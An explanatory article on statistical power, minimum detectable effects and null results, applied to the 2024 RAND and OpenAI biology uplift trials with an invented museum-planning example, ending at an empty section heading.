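# Statistical power and null results in the 2024 biology uplift trials

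## What does "no significant difference" mean in an uplift trial?

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task when an AI model is added to the resources they already have. This improvement is called uplift. The organisers split participants into two groups at random, give only one group the model and compare the scores. Much of the interest in these trials comes from biosecurity, where people worry that a chatbot could bring an attacker closer to a workable biological weapon. The AI Safety Institute, a British government body, describes these trials as comparing harmful uses of AI with the use of existing tools such as internet search.

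The meaning of "uplift" varies. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define it as the increase in an adversary's capability over what public research and tools already allow. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has sometimes used the word for the gain from one model version to the next. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift" a misnomer for such studies, because not all of them find that people do better with AI.

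The control group, or internet-only arm, may search the web but may not use a language model. Without a control group, a trial could show only that a chatbot gives out dangerous information, which researchers already knew. Much of that information is also on the web, so the trial needs to measure what the model adds. Keeping the control group away from AI has become harder since search engines began to build it in, as McCaslin and colleagues point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations. In the laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block all known language-model tools.

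Two early trials appeared within days of each other in January 2024. The first came from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams play attackers and write plans, which experts scored. They found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. They concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with, but added that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

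OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran the second trial with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students answered research questions, half of each group with help from GPT-4. Those with the model scored a little higher on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

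Both trials gave null results, meaning that the differences they measured did not reach statistical significance. This is a weaker finding than "the model made no difference". A test may come out non-significant because there is no effect, or because there is one and the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this problem the dilemma of the nonrejected null hypothesis.

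### An invented trial

Suppose 64 volunteers each write a plan for moving a small museum to a new building. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use a chatbot. Examiners score every plan from 0 to 10. In both groups the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is roughly how far a typical score is from its group's average. The internet-only group averages 5.0 and the chatbot group averages 5.9, an observed difference of 0.9 points.

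The null hypothesis is that the chatbot has no effect and that the 0.9-point difference came from luck, perhaps because a few good planners landed in the chatbot arm. To judge this, the organisers need the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if they repeated the trial many times with new volunteers. With n people in each arm and a standard deviation of s, the standard error is s × √(2/n), because each average has a variance of s²/n and the two variances add. Here s is 2 points and n is 32, so the standard error is 2 × √(2/32), or 0.5 points. The observed difference is therefore 1.8 standard errors from zero.

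If the null hypothesis were true, about 7% of such trials would show a difference of 0.9 points or more in either direction. This proportion, 0.07, is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in this trial requires a difference of at least 0.98 points (1.96 standard errors). The museum trial's difference of 0.9 points is slightly too small, so its result is null.

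That p-value does not mean there is a 7% chance that the chatbot is useless. The American Statistical Association warned against this reading in 2016. Another of its six principles, which Retraction Watch's *We’re using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists, is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect.

The confidence interval shows how large the effect could be, because it is the range of true effects that the data do not reject. At the usual 95% level, it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, here from −0.08 to 1.88 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes 1.8 points, which would be a large gain for people who average 5. A true gain of 1.8 fits the data as well as a true gain of zero, since the observed difference of 0.9 is halfway between them. "No significant difference" in this trial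 means that 64 people were too few to tell whether the chatbot has no effect or a large one.

The p-value of 0.07 came from a two-sided test, which counts surprising results in both directions. A one-sided test counts only improvements, which halves the p-value to 0.036 and makes the same data significant. Choosing a one-sided test is legitimate if the organisers do so before they see the scores, and it makes sense when only an improvement would be worrying. OpenAI's tests were one-sided.

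Any threshold allows two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a significant result when there is no real effect, and a threshold of 0.05 lets this happen in one out of twenty such trials. A false negative is a non-significant result when the effect is real. How often that happens depends on the threshold, the size of the effect, the spread of the scores and the number of people. OpenAI noted that many statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, but that false negatives may be much more serious in tests of dangerous capabilities. Hoenig and Heisey had made the same complaint about public health and regulation, where wrongly concluding that something is harmless is often the worse mistake.

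### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial gives a significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists. It equals one minus the false negative rate. The museum trial has only a 17% chance of reaching significance if the chatbot really adds half a point, a 52% chance if it adds 1 point, and a 98% chance if it adds 2 points.

One can also run the calculation backwards, by fixing the power and asking how large the effect has to be. The answer is the minimum detectable effect, and the customary power is 80%. The derivation takes two steps:

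1. To be significant in a two-sided test at 0.05, the observed difference has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors above zero.
2. If the chatbot has a true effect, the observed differences from repeated trials scatter around that effect in a bell curve. For 80% of them to clear the line, the true effect has to lie 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

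So the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In the museum trial that is 1.4 points.

Points on one examiner's scale are hard to compare with points on another's, so researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. This gives the standardised effect, d. The observed 0.9 points are a d of 0.45. Dividing the standard error, s × √(2/n), by s leaves √(2/n), and the general formula for two equal groups is

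d = (z for the threshold + z for the power) × √(2/n)

where n is the number in each group and the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual case. A published calculation offers a check. Clay Ford, in the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* (2021), used statistical software to find how many people a trial needs for a 90% chance of detecting a d of 0.1, and got about 2,102 per group. The formula, with 1.28 as the z for 90% power, gives almost the same number.

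Because n sits under a square root, sensitivity is expensive. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many people:

| People in each arm | Minimum detectable effect (d) | In points, if the standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.40 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 512 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them. The studies had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly into two arms, has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.53 standard deviations.

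The formula understates the smallest effect that a very small trial can reliably detect. It treats the standard deviation as known, but the organisers have to estimate it from the same few scores. With ten people in each arm, the formula gives a d of 1.25 and an exact calculation gives 1.32, and the gap widens as the groups shrink.

The minimum detectable effect also depends on the significance threshold. A one-sided test at 0.05 lowers it from 1.4 points to 1.24 in the museum trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That would raise the minimum detectable effect to 1.8 points, making it easier for a trial meant to catch a danger to miss a real one. The paper also advises researchers to report effect sizes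 with confidence intervals and to drop the labels "significant" and "non-significant".

For a trial to detect an effect reliably, the effect must be larger than the smallest difference that would be statistically significant. In the museum trial, that difference is 0.98 points. If the chatbot's true effect were exactly 0.98 points, repeated trials would give differences scattered evenly around 0.98. About half would fall below it, so the trial would miss the effect about half the time. An effect that the trial would detect four times out of five has to be about 43% larger (2.80 standard errors rather than 1.96).

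### Power worked out from the result

After a null result, people naturally ask whether the trial had enough power. They often answer by calculating the power the trial would have if the true effect equaled the observed one, which is called observed power or post hoc power. In the museum trial, the observed effect was 0.9 points and the observed power was 44%, which seems to suggest that the trial was too small.

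It is no discovery at all. Hoenig and Heisey showed that observed power is only the p-value in another form. For a one-sided test the formula is

observed power = 1 − Φ(z for the threshold − z observed)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The only thing from the data on the right-hand side is the observed z, and anyone who knows the p-value knows that too. (A two-sided test adds a tiny correction.) When the p-value is exactly at the threshold, the two z values cancel and observed power is 50%, for the reason given above. When the p-value is higher, observed power is lower. A test like this can therefore never produce the reassuring combination of a clearly non-significant result and high observed power, however good the trial was.

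Ford illustrated this by simulation. In his first example, he drew ten scores for each of two groups whose true averages differed by 0.1, so he knew there was a real effect. The p-value was 0.72 and the observed power was 5%. Over 2,000 repetitions, high p-values always came with low observed power.

Using observed power to weigh evidence can even rank null results in the wrong order. Suppose a second museum trial of the same size had a difference of only 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.69 and an observed power of 7%. Someone who gives a null result more weight when observed power is high would treat the first trial, at 44%, as better evidence that the chatbot does nothing, even though that trial's result was nearly statistically significant.

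Some power calculations are still valid after a trial has ended. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), a blog post by Replication Index, relays other researchers' caution against extending the criticism of observed power to all of them. Researchers can still calculate the chance that a trial of this size would detect an effect that matters, if they take the size of that effect from somewhere other than the trial's own result. The minimum detectable effect is one such calculation. It uses the number of people and the spread of the scores, but not the difference between the groups.

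Even so, the detectable effect describes the trial's sensitivity and is not an upper limit on the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating it as one. The museum trial had a 95% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.8 points, but its null result doesn't rule out a gain of that size, because the observed difference was 0.9 and the confidence interval includes 1.8. *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a review of Hoenig and Heisey's paper, is less strict and accepts the detectable effect as a decent rule of thumb for the uncertainty left by a null result, though it agrees that the confidence interval is a better measure. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test, which assumes that the effect is large unless the data provide enough evidence against it.

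## How large an effect could RAND's twelve teams detect?

Mouton and colleagues estimated that RAND's sample could have detected a change of "approximately 1.0" point on a 9-point scale, and that a sample ten times larger could have detected the 0.22-point difference they observed. Both estimates turn out to be optimistic when checked against the individual team scores, all of which are printed in the report.

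### Four scenarios with three cells each

RAND wrote four fictional scenarios and randomly assigned twelve teams of three people, which it called cells, to scenarios and tools. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, another also had a language model that the report calls LLM A, and the third had the internet and a different model, LLM B. Four cells therefore worked without a model and eight worked with one. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task, so a single plan could take up to 240 hours of work.

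Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) before meeting for two days. At the meeting, the judge who had given a plan the lowest score explained that score first, followed by the judge who had given the highest. After discussing the plan, all eight judges gave it a final score.

A plan therefore had two ratings, one for biological and one for operational feasibility. RAND combined them into a viability score by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product. The internet-only cell in the first scenario had ratings of 3.75 and 2.75, so its score was √(3.75 × 2.75) = 3.21. Plans with uneven ratings score lower under a geometric mean than under an ordinary average. Ratings of 5 and 1, for example, give 2.2 instead of 3. RAND reasoned that an attack needs both parts to work. The choice hardly affected the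 main result, since ordinary averages of the published ratings also put the cells with a model 0.22 points behind.

### Why the sample is twelve

People often give the size of this trial as 45, the number of researchers RAND thanks for taking part (27 of its own and 18 from Gryphon Scientific). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists 45 as the sample size and describes OpenAI's trial, with 100 participants, as more than twice as large. Gupta and colleagues instead count 15 cells, and print the p-value of 0.64 beside that number.

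The 45 people formed 15 cells. RAND added three of these cells, whose members had different backgrounds, to one scenario and left them out of its main comparison. The p-value of 0.64 comes from the other twelve cells, whose 36 members produced twelve plans with one viability score each.

Statisticians settle such questions by asking what the experimenters randomised. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, write that "sample size is where you randomise". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one male and one female five times each gives ten numbers, and so does weighing five males and five females once. Only the second set can be used to compare the sexes, because a difference in the first could reflect a quirk of either mouse. Treating repeated measurements as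 separate subjects is called pseudoreplication, and it makes a sample look larger than it is. Lazic and colleagues found it in 46% of a random sample of 200 animal studies, and only 22% had clearly counted the right units.

RAND randomised cells of three people. The members of a cell worked on the same plan with the same tools, so a brilliant or quarrelsome member affected the score for all three. Counting the members separately would mean entering one score three times. OpenAI's participants worked alone, as Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. OpenAI's trial therefore had about twice as many participants as RAND's but about eight times as many independent results.

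The eight judges do not enlarge the sample either. Their scores are repeated measurements of the same twelve plans, like weighing one mouse several times. More judges would still help a little, by making each plan's score more precise. The variance of a cell's score has two parts:

variance of a score = variance between cells + (variance between judges ÷ number of judges)

Only the second part shrinks as judges are added. Suppose disagreement among the judges made up a fifth of the total variance. Doubling the number of judges would halve that fifth, cutting the standard error by about 5%. Doubling the number of cells would cut it by 29%. The fifth is only illustrative, but RAND reports that the judges broadly agreed on most plans from the start, so their disagreement probably added little noise. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* likewise recommends adding units once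 the measurements within a unit are reasonably precise.

### Rebuilding the main test

These are the twelve viability scores:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30 and the four without averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64). In RAND's separate comparisons of each model with the internet alone, cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher (p = 0.87) and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

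The report gives t-values and p-values but no standard errors, and the standard error is what determines the trial's sensitivity. The scores are enough to recover it. Among the internet-only cells the variance is 0.34, and among the cells with a model it is 0.99. Dividing each by its number of cells and adding gives

standard error = √(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) = 0.46 points

Dividing the difference of −0.22 by 0.46 gives −0.49, the t-value that RAND printed. This is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. The more traditional Student's t-test, which assumes equal spreads, gives a t-value of −0.41 and a p-value of 0.69, so RAND evidently used Welch's. Welch's test also reproduces the published t-values for the two models, 0.17 and −1.29.

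With so few scores, a t-test needs a higher threshold than the 1.96 standard errors used for the museum trial. The threshold depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate the standard error. Welch's formula gives about 9.5 degrees of freedom for RAND's trial, so the threshold for a two-sided test at 0.05 is 2.24 standard errors.

### The one-point claim

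Multiplying that threshold by the standard error gives 2.24 × 0.46, or 1.03 points, the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. This closely matches RAND's "approximately 1.0". *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* (Perugini, Gambarota and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the critical effect size and recommends it for judging someone else's non-significant result when nobody calculated the power in advance.

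RAND presented its critical effect size as the change in performance that its sample "could have statistically detected". But a critical effect size applies to observed differences and, as in the museum trial, a true effect of that size would go undetected about half the time.

Taking the rebuilt standard error as correct, the chance of a significant result for various true effects is approximately as follows:

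| True change in viability score | Statistical power |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 84% |
| 2.0 | 97% |

The trial had the customary 80% power to detect an improvement of about 1.4 points. The average internet-only plan scored 3.5, between RAND's descriptions of a plan with "significant flaws" (3) and one with "multiple flaws" (4). An improvement of 1.4 points would have raised that average to about 4.9, close to "several modest flaws" (5). The trial would have missed a half-point improvement five times out of six.

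*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power in studies of harmful uplift, to guard against false negatives. At 95% power instead of 80%, RAND's minimum detectable effect is about 1.8 points.

An effect of 1.4 points is a standardised effect size (d) of about 1.6, since the pooled standard deviation of the scores is close to 0.9. That is very large for research on people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers who have no better benchmark to plan for a d of 0.3 to 0.4, which would be about a third of a point on RAND's scale.

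Counting people instead of teams makes the trial look much more sensitive than this. If 36 people had produced 36 independent scores with the same spread, the standard error would have been 0.26 and the minimum detectable effect about 0.75 points. Calculating power from a sample size of 45 would overstate the trial's sensitivity even more.

The figure of 1.4 points is also uncertain, because it depends on how much cells' scores vary, and twelve scores give only a rough estimate of that. The standard deviation was 0.58 for the internet-only cells and 0.99 for the cells with a model. This may mean that models helped some teams and hindered others, or it may be chance, since only four cells had no model. If it is chance, it makes sense to pool the two groups, which raises the standard error to 0.55 and the minimum detectable effect to 1.7 points. The pooled standard deviation is itself uncertain,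 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.6 if scores are normally distributed. The minimum detectable effect could therefore be as low as 1.2 points or as high as 3.

Much of the spread probably came from the people in the cells. RAND thought that differences between cells in background, skills and approach mattered far more than access to a model. It suggested using more cells or making them more alike, either of which would improve sensitivity.

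The separate tests of the two models are weaker than the combined one because each compares only four cells with four others. LLM A's scores were especially scattered, from 2.37 to 5.11, and the standard error of its comparison is 0.69 points. An observed difference needed to reach 1.9 points to be significant, and the test had 80% power only for a true gain of roughly 2.5 points or more. For LLM B, those figures are 1.1 and 1.5 points.

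The combined test averages over two models that may not be equally useful. RAND noticed that the models' safeguards seemed to differ and suggested that their risks might too. If one model helped and the other did nothing, the combined effect would be half the helpful model's effect, so that model would have needed to add nearly 3 points to bring the average up to 1.4.

### The tenfold claim

RAND also stated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger, other things being equal. This doesn't fit with its first statement. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many cells would reduce it by a factor of about 3.2, from 0.46 to 0.14 points. The smallest significant difference would fall from 1.03 to about 0.29 points, so an observed difference of 0.22 would still not be significant (p ≈ 0.13).

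For a difference of 0.22 to be just significant, the standard error has to be 0.22/1.96, or about 0.11 points. That is a quarter of the trial's actual standard error, so the trial would need about 16 times as many cells, or a little over 190. A one-sided test would lower the requirement to about 11 times as many, which is closer to RAND's figure. RAND may have assumed a one-sided test, although the p-values in the report are two-sided.

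Sixteen times is only enough for an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.22. To have an 80% chance, the true effect must be 2.80 standard errors, and the calculation becomes

(2.80 × 0.457 / 0.2225)² ≈ 33

A trial thirty-three times the size of RAND's would have about 400 cells and need 1,200 participants. At RAND's limit of 80 hours each, they could spend 96,000 hours on the task, or nearly 50 years of full-time work for one person. A trial ten times the size of RAND's would have about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect.

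| Number of cells | Multiple of RAND's trial | Chance of detecting a true change of 0.22 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 7% |
| 120 | 10 | 34% |
| 194 | 16 | 50% |
| 397 | 33 | 80% |

A sensible trial would aim to detect the smallest uplift that matters, which could be larger or smaller than the 0.22 points RAND observed. It would therefore not necessarily need 400 cells.

The difference was also in the reassuring direction, with plans written using a language model scoring lower. Walsh wrote that with many more participants, the same score differences in the RAND and OpenAI trials could have been significant. That would have meant a significant uplift in OpenAI's trial, but significantly worse plans with a language model in RAND's. The concern about RAND's sample size is that, with so few cells, those using a model that really helped could easily have scored slightly lower than those without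 one.

### What matching by scenario allows

The main test treats the twelve cells as two unrelated groups, but RAND matched them by scenario, with one cell of each kind in every scenario. Some scenarios may have been harder than others, and comparing cells within a scenario removes that source of variation. Lazic and colleagues, in *Training in experimental design and statistics is essential* (2018), recommend accounting for such matching in the analysis.

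Adding the scenario to the model changes little in RAND's case. The standard error is still 0.46 points, and the p-value is 0.65. Estimating the differences between scenarios uses three degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold for significance, and the minimum detectable effect is about 1.5 points.

Matching also allows a test that doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. If the models made no difference, each plan would have had the same score whichever tools its cell had, and chance would have determined only which of the three cells in each scenario was the internet-only one. With three possibilities in each of four scenarios, there were 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 equally likely assignments. A permutation test calculates the difference for all 81 and counts how many are at least as favourable to the models as the real one.

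For RAND's scores the count is 56 out of 81, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.69. A two-sided test, which counts differences at least as far from the average in either direction, gives 0.65. The null result evidently doesn't depend on the t-test's assumptions.

The permutation test also shows that the design left little room for a positive finding. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/81, or 0.012, which would have required the internet-only cell to come last in all four scenarios. For a p-value below 0.05, the real draw would have had to be among the four most favourable of the 81 possible draws. With these twelve scores, the cells with a model would have had to lead by at least 0.76 points.

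The test is even less able to detect an effect for a single model. Comparing LLM A with the internet alone leaves two cells in each scenario, which gives only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible draws, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. Even if LLM A had beaten the internet-only cell in every scenario, by any number of points, the result would not have reached significance in this test.

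Something close to that happened with operational feasibility, one of the two ratings that make up the viability score. Cells with LLM A scored higher than the internet-only cells in three scenarios and equalled them in the fourth, with an average lead of 0.88 points. RAND reported a p-value of 0.14 and suggested that the lead might be random variation, since it was the only one of four such comparisons (two models, two ratings) that favoured a model. The biological feasibility rating, on which the same cells were half a point behind, gives that explanation some support. But no other draw would have favoured LLM A more, and only one, which swaps the two tied cells, would have favoured it equally. Even this result gives a one-sided p-value of 2/16, or 0.125, in the permutation test.

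## How large an effect could OpenAI's 100 participants detect?

OpenAI described its trial as the largest human evaluation so far of AI's effect on access to biorisk information. It conceded that 100 participants gave it the statistical power to detect "only very large effect sizes". It didn't say how large, but that can be calculated from the number of people in each arm.

### Two trials of fifty

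The 50 experts had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience. The 50 students had taken at least one university biology course, though as a group they were more educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to a random half of each cohort, creating four arms of 25 people. Everyone did the same five research tasks, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant needed about three hours, and two of the 100 ran out of time.

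The trial used five measures. Gryphon's graders scored every answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether the participant had used the model. The other two were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty.

Averaged over the tasks, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. Innovation scores were low in every arm. OpenAI found no significant difference in perceived difficulty and no sign that the model saved time. It was wary of the gain in completeness because language models write long answers, while people searching the web don't always note every detail they find.

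OpenAI's study was, for most purposes, two trials of 50 people each, one with experts and one with students. Each trial compared 25 people with 25 others, so the study did not have the power of a comparison of 50 with 50. OpenAI had good reason to test the cohorts separately, because they differed in both their training and the model they used. The experts had a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which sometimes refused.

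OpenAI randomised people, so the five tasks don't make either trial larger, even though the participants wrote about 500 answers. RAND's eight judges didn't enlarge its sample either. Averaging five answers does give a steadier measure of each person. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, contains a comparable case, in which sampling ten answers to each question instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Ten times as many independent questions would have cut it to about 4.2%.

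### Why the trial was small

OpenAI said it stopped at 100 participants partly because of money and time. It also wanted to expose as few people to information about biological threats as it could without undermining the trial. Every run of the evaluation teaches a new group of people something about these threats, and OpenAI expected to repeat it and other developers to run their own.

Security was probably a bigger obstacle than fees. The expert sessions took place at a guarded site, where staff confiscated phones and watched participants' screens. Walsh reports that the experts earned $100 an hour, so five hours for all 50 of them would have cost $25,000.

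Exposing more people to the tasks carries a real risk, and detecting smaller effects requires many more people because the minimum detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. To halve that effect in both cohorts, OpenAI would have had to put 400 people through the tasks instead of 100. Screening limits the danger from any one person, since all 400 would have passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement, as the first 100 did.

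A paired design, in which each participant did some tasks with the model and some without, might have made the trial more sensitive without exposing anyone else. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that detecting a standardised effect of 0.5 takes 63 people in each of two separate groups, but only 34 people in total with a paired comparison. (The two effects are on the same scale only if a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5.) A paired design would have had problems in this trial, though, because the tasks differed in difficulty and participants might have carried over what they had learned from the model.

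OpenAI planned to use the results in power calculations for later versions of the trial. For such calculations, Naqvi and colleagues advise taking only the spread of the scores from a small first study, because its estimate of the effect is too uncertain.

### The detectable effect

OpenAI used one-sided tests, for which the z value at a threshold of 0.05 is 1.645. With 25 people in each arm and 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is

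d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) = 0.70

A two-sided test raises the smallest detectable effect to a d of 0.79. As a check, the power analysis in the simulation study *Accuracy when inferential statistics are used as measurement tools* called for 26 people per group to detect a d of 0.8 with a two-sided test. Accounting for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation adds only about 0.01 or 0.02 at this sample size, but OpenAI's correction for multiple tests raised the smallest detectable effect considerably.

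Combining the cohorts gives 50 people in each arm and a minimum detectable effect of 0.50. The table shows how often one-sided tests at the 0.05 level would detect true effects of various sizes.

| True effect (d) | Power in one cohort | Power with the cohorts combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 97% |

The combined figures assume that the model helps both cohorts equally. If only the experts benefit, the combined effect is half of theirs, so they would have to gain a full standard deviation for it to reach 0.50. In that case, testing the experts alone would be better.

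By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. According to Naqvi and colleagues, studies in the health professions typically find effects of 0.7 to 1.0 when they compare some teaching with none, but only 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active methods. OpenAI's control group had an active method, the internet. The test in either cohort would usually have missed a benefit from GPT-4 similar to that of replacing a decent course with a better one, but would usually have found one similar to that of giving lessons to people who had none.

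OpenAI's trial was still much more sensitive than RAND's, where the detectable effect was about 1.6 standard deviations in a two-sided test.

### From standard deviations to points

OpenAI reports the average gains without standard deviations, but an upper limit for the experts' standard deviation can be calculated from a footnote. According to the footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. A one-sided t-test with 50 people needs a difference of at least 1.68 standard errors to be significant. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error was therefore at most 0.88/1.68, or 0.52 points. Dividing by √(2/25), for two groups of 25, gives a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points. If the footnote refers to both cohorts together, the limit is about 1.7.

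At a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the minimum detectable effect for the experts' average accuracy is about 1.3 points out of 10. It would be less if their scores were closer together. (As in the museum trial, a smaller observed gain can still be significant.)

The spread of the students' scores is a guess. If it matched the upper limit for the experts' spread, the students' gain of 0.25 was less than a fifth of the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect, and detecting a true gain of 0.25 would take roughly 700 students in each arm.

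OpenAI also tested each task separately. Scores on one task vary more than averages over five, so the detectable effects are larger. The scoring probably widened the spread further. As Walsh explains, participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, even if they had those right, and so could end up with much the same score as someone who had found nothing. These are the effects, in points, that the tests could detect under different assumptions about the spread:

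| Standard deviation | One cohort, one-sided | One cohort, two-sided | Cohorts combined, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation cannot be much above 4.5, which is its value when half the participants score 1 and the other half score 10. Even then, a one-sided test on one cohort could detect a gain of 3.2 points. For a single task with a more ordinary standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, the smallest detectable gain would be 1.4 to 2.1 points.

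The trial had even less power to compare the cohorts with each other. The experts' gain in accuracy was 0.63 points larger than the students', which is only weak evidence that GPT-4 helps people who already know biology more than people who don't. The standard error of the difference between the two gains is √2 times that of each gain. With a standard deviation of 1.9 in both cohorts, it is about 0.75 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.4. The experts would have had to gain about 2.1 points more than the students for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a significant difference could have come from the experts' less restricted model rather than their knowledge of biology. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts because its students were not typical.

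### One expert against four

A model that lifted everyone's score from 2 to 4 out of 10 would raise the average a good deal without bringing anyone near a complete answer. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

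Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the study, singled out one task in OpenAI's table, on which four of the 25 experts with the model scored 8 or more, compared with one of the 25 without it. He suggested that this could be read as experts being four times more likely to succeed with the model's help, and found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned it.

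The ratio is correct, but it depends on five people. Suppose the model made no difference and the same five experts would have scored 8 or more in either arm, so that only chance decided which arm they were in. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose which five of the 50 experts are the high scorers. In 316,250 of them, exactly four of the five are in the model arm, and in 53,130 all five are. These make up 17% of the total, so the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.17. OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which doesn't treat the total of five as fixed, has somewhat more power, and gives about 0.12.

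The confidence interval for the ratio is extremely wide. By the usual approximation, which works with the logarithm of the ratio, the standard error is

√(1/4 − 1/25 + 1/1 − 1/25) = 1.08

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. The data are compatible with a model that halves an expert's chance of a high score and with one that multiplies it by thirty. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the single success in the internet-only arm (the 1/1 in the formula). If one more expert there had reached 8, the ratio would have been 2.

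Most people would want to know about a model that raised the success rate from 4% to 16%, so it makes sense to ask how often a trial of this size would notice one. With 25 people in each arm, Fisher's test would find it about 22% of the time. Naqvi and colleagues give a formula for the number of people needed when the outcome is yes or no, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates:

n per arm = (z for the threshold + z for the power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

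For a one-sided test with 80% power, this gives 75 people in each arm, about three times the 25 experts OpenAI had in each. Another common approximation gives 70, and Fisher's test requires more than either. With 25 experts in each arm, the success rate would have to rise from 4% to roughly 30% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Marcus also argued from the pattern across tasks. On all five, more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it. If the model did nothing, Marcus reasoned, the chance of this would be one in 32, the same as five coins all landing tails. That calculation treats the five results as independent, but they weren't, because the same 50 experts did every task. If random assignment happened to put more of the able experts in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on all five. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tasks, for example,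 the chance of this would be about one in six. The pattern is some evidence of a benefit, but much weaker evidence than Marcus's figure implies.

### What the cut-off costs

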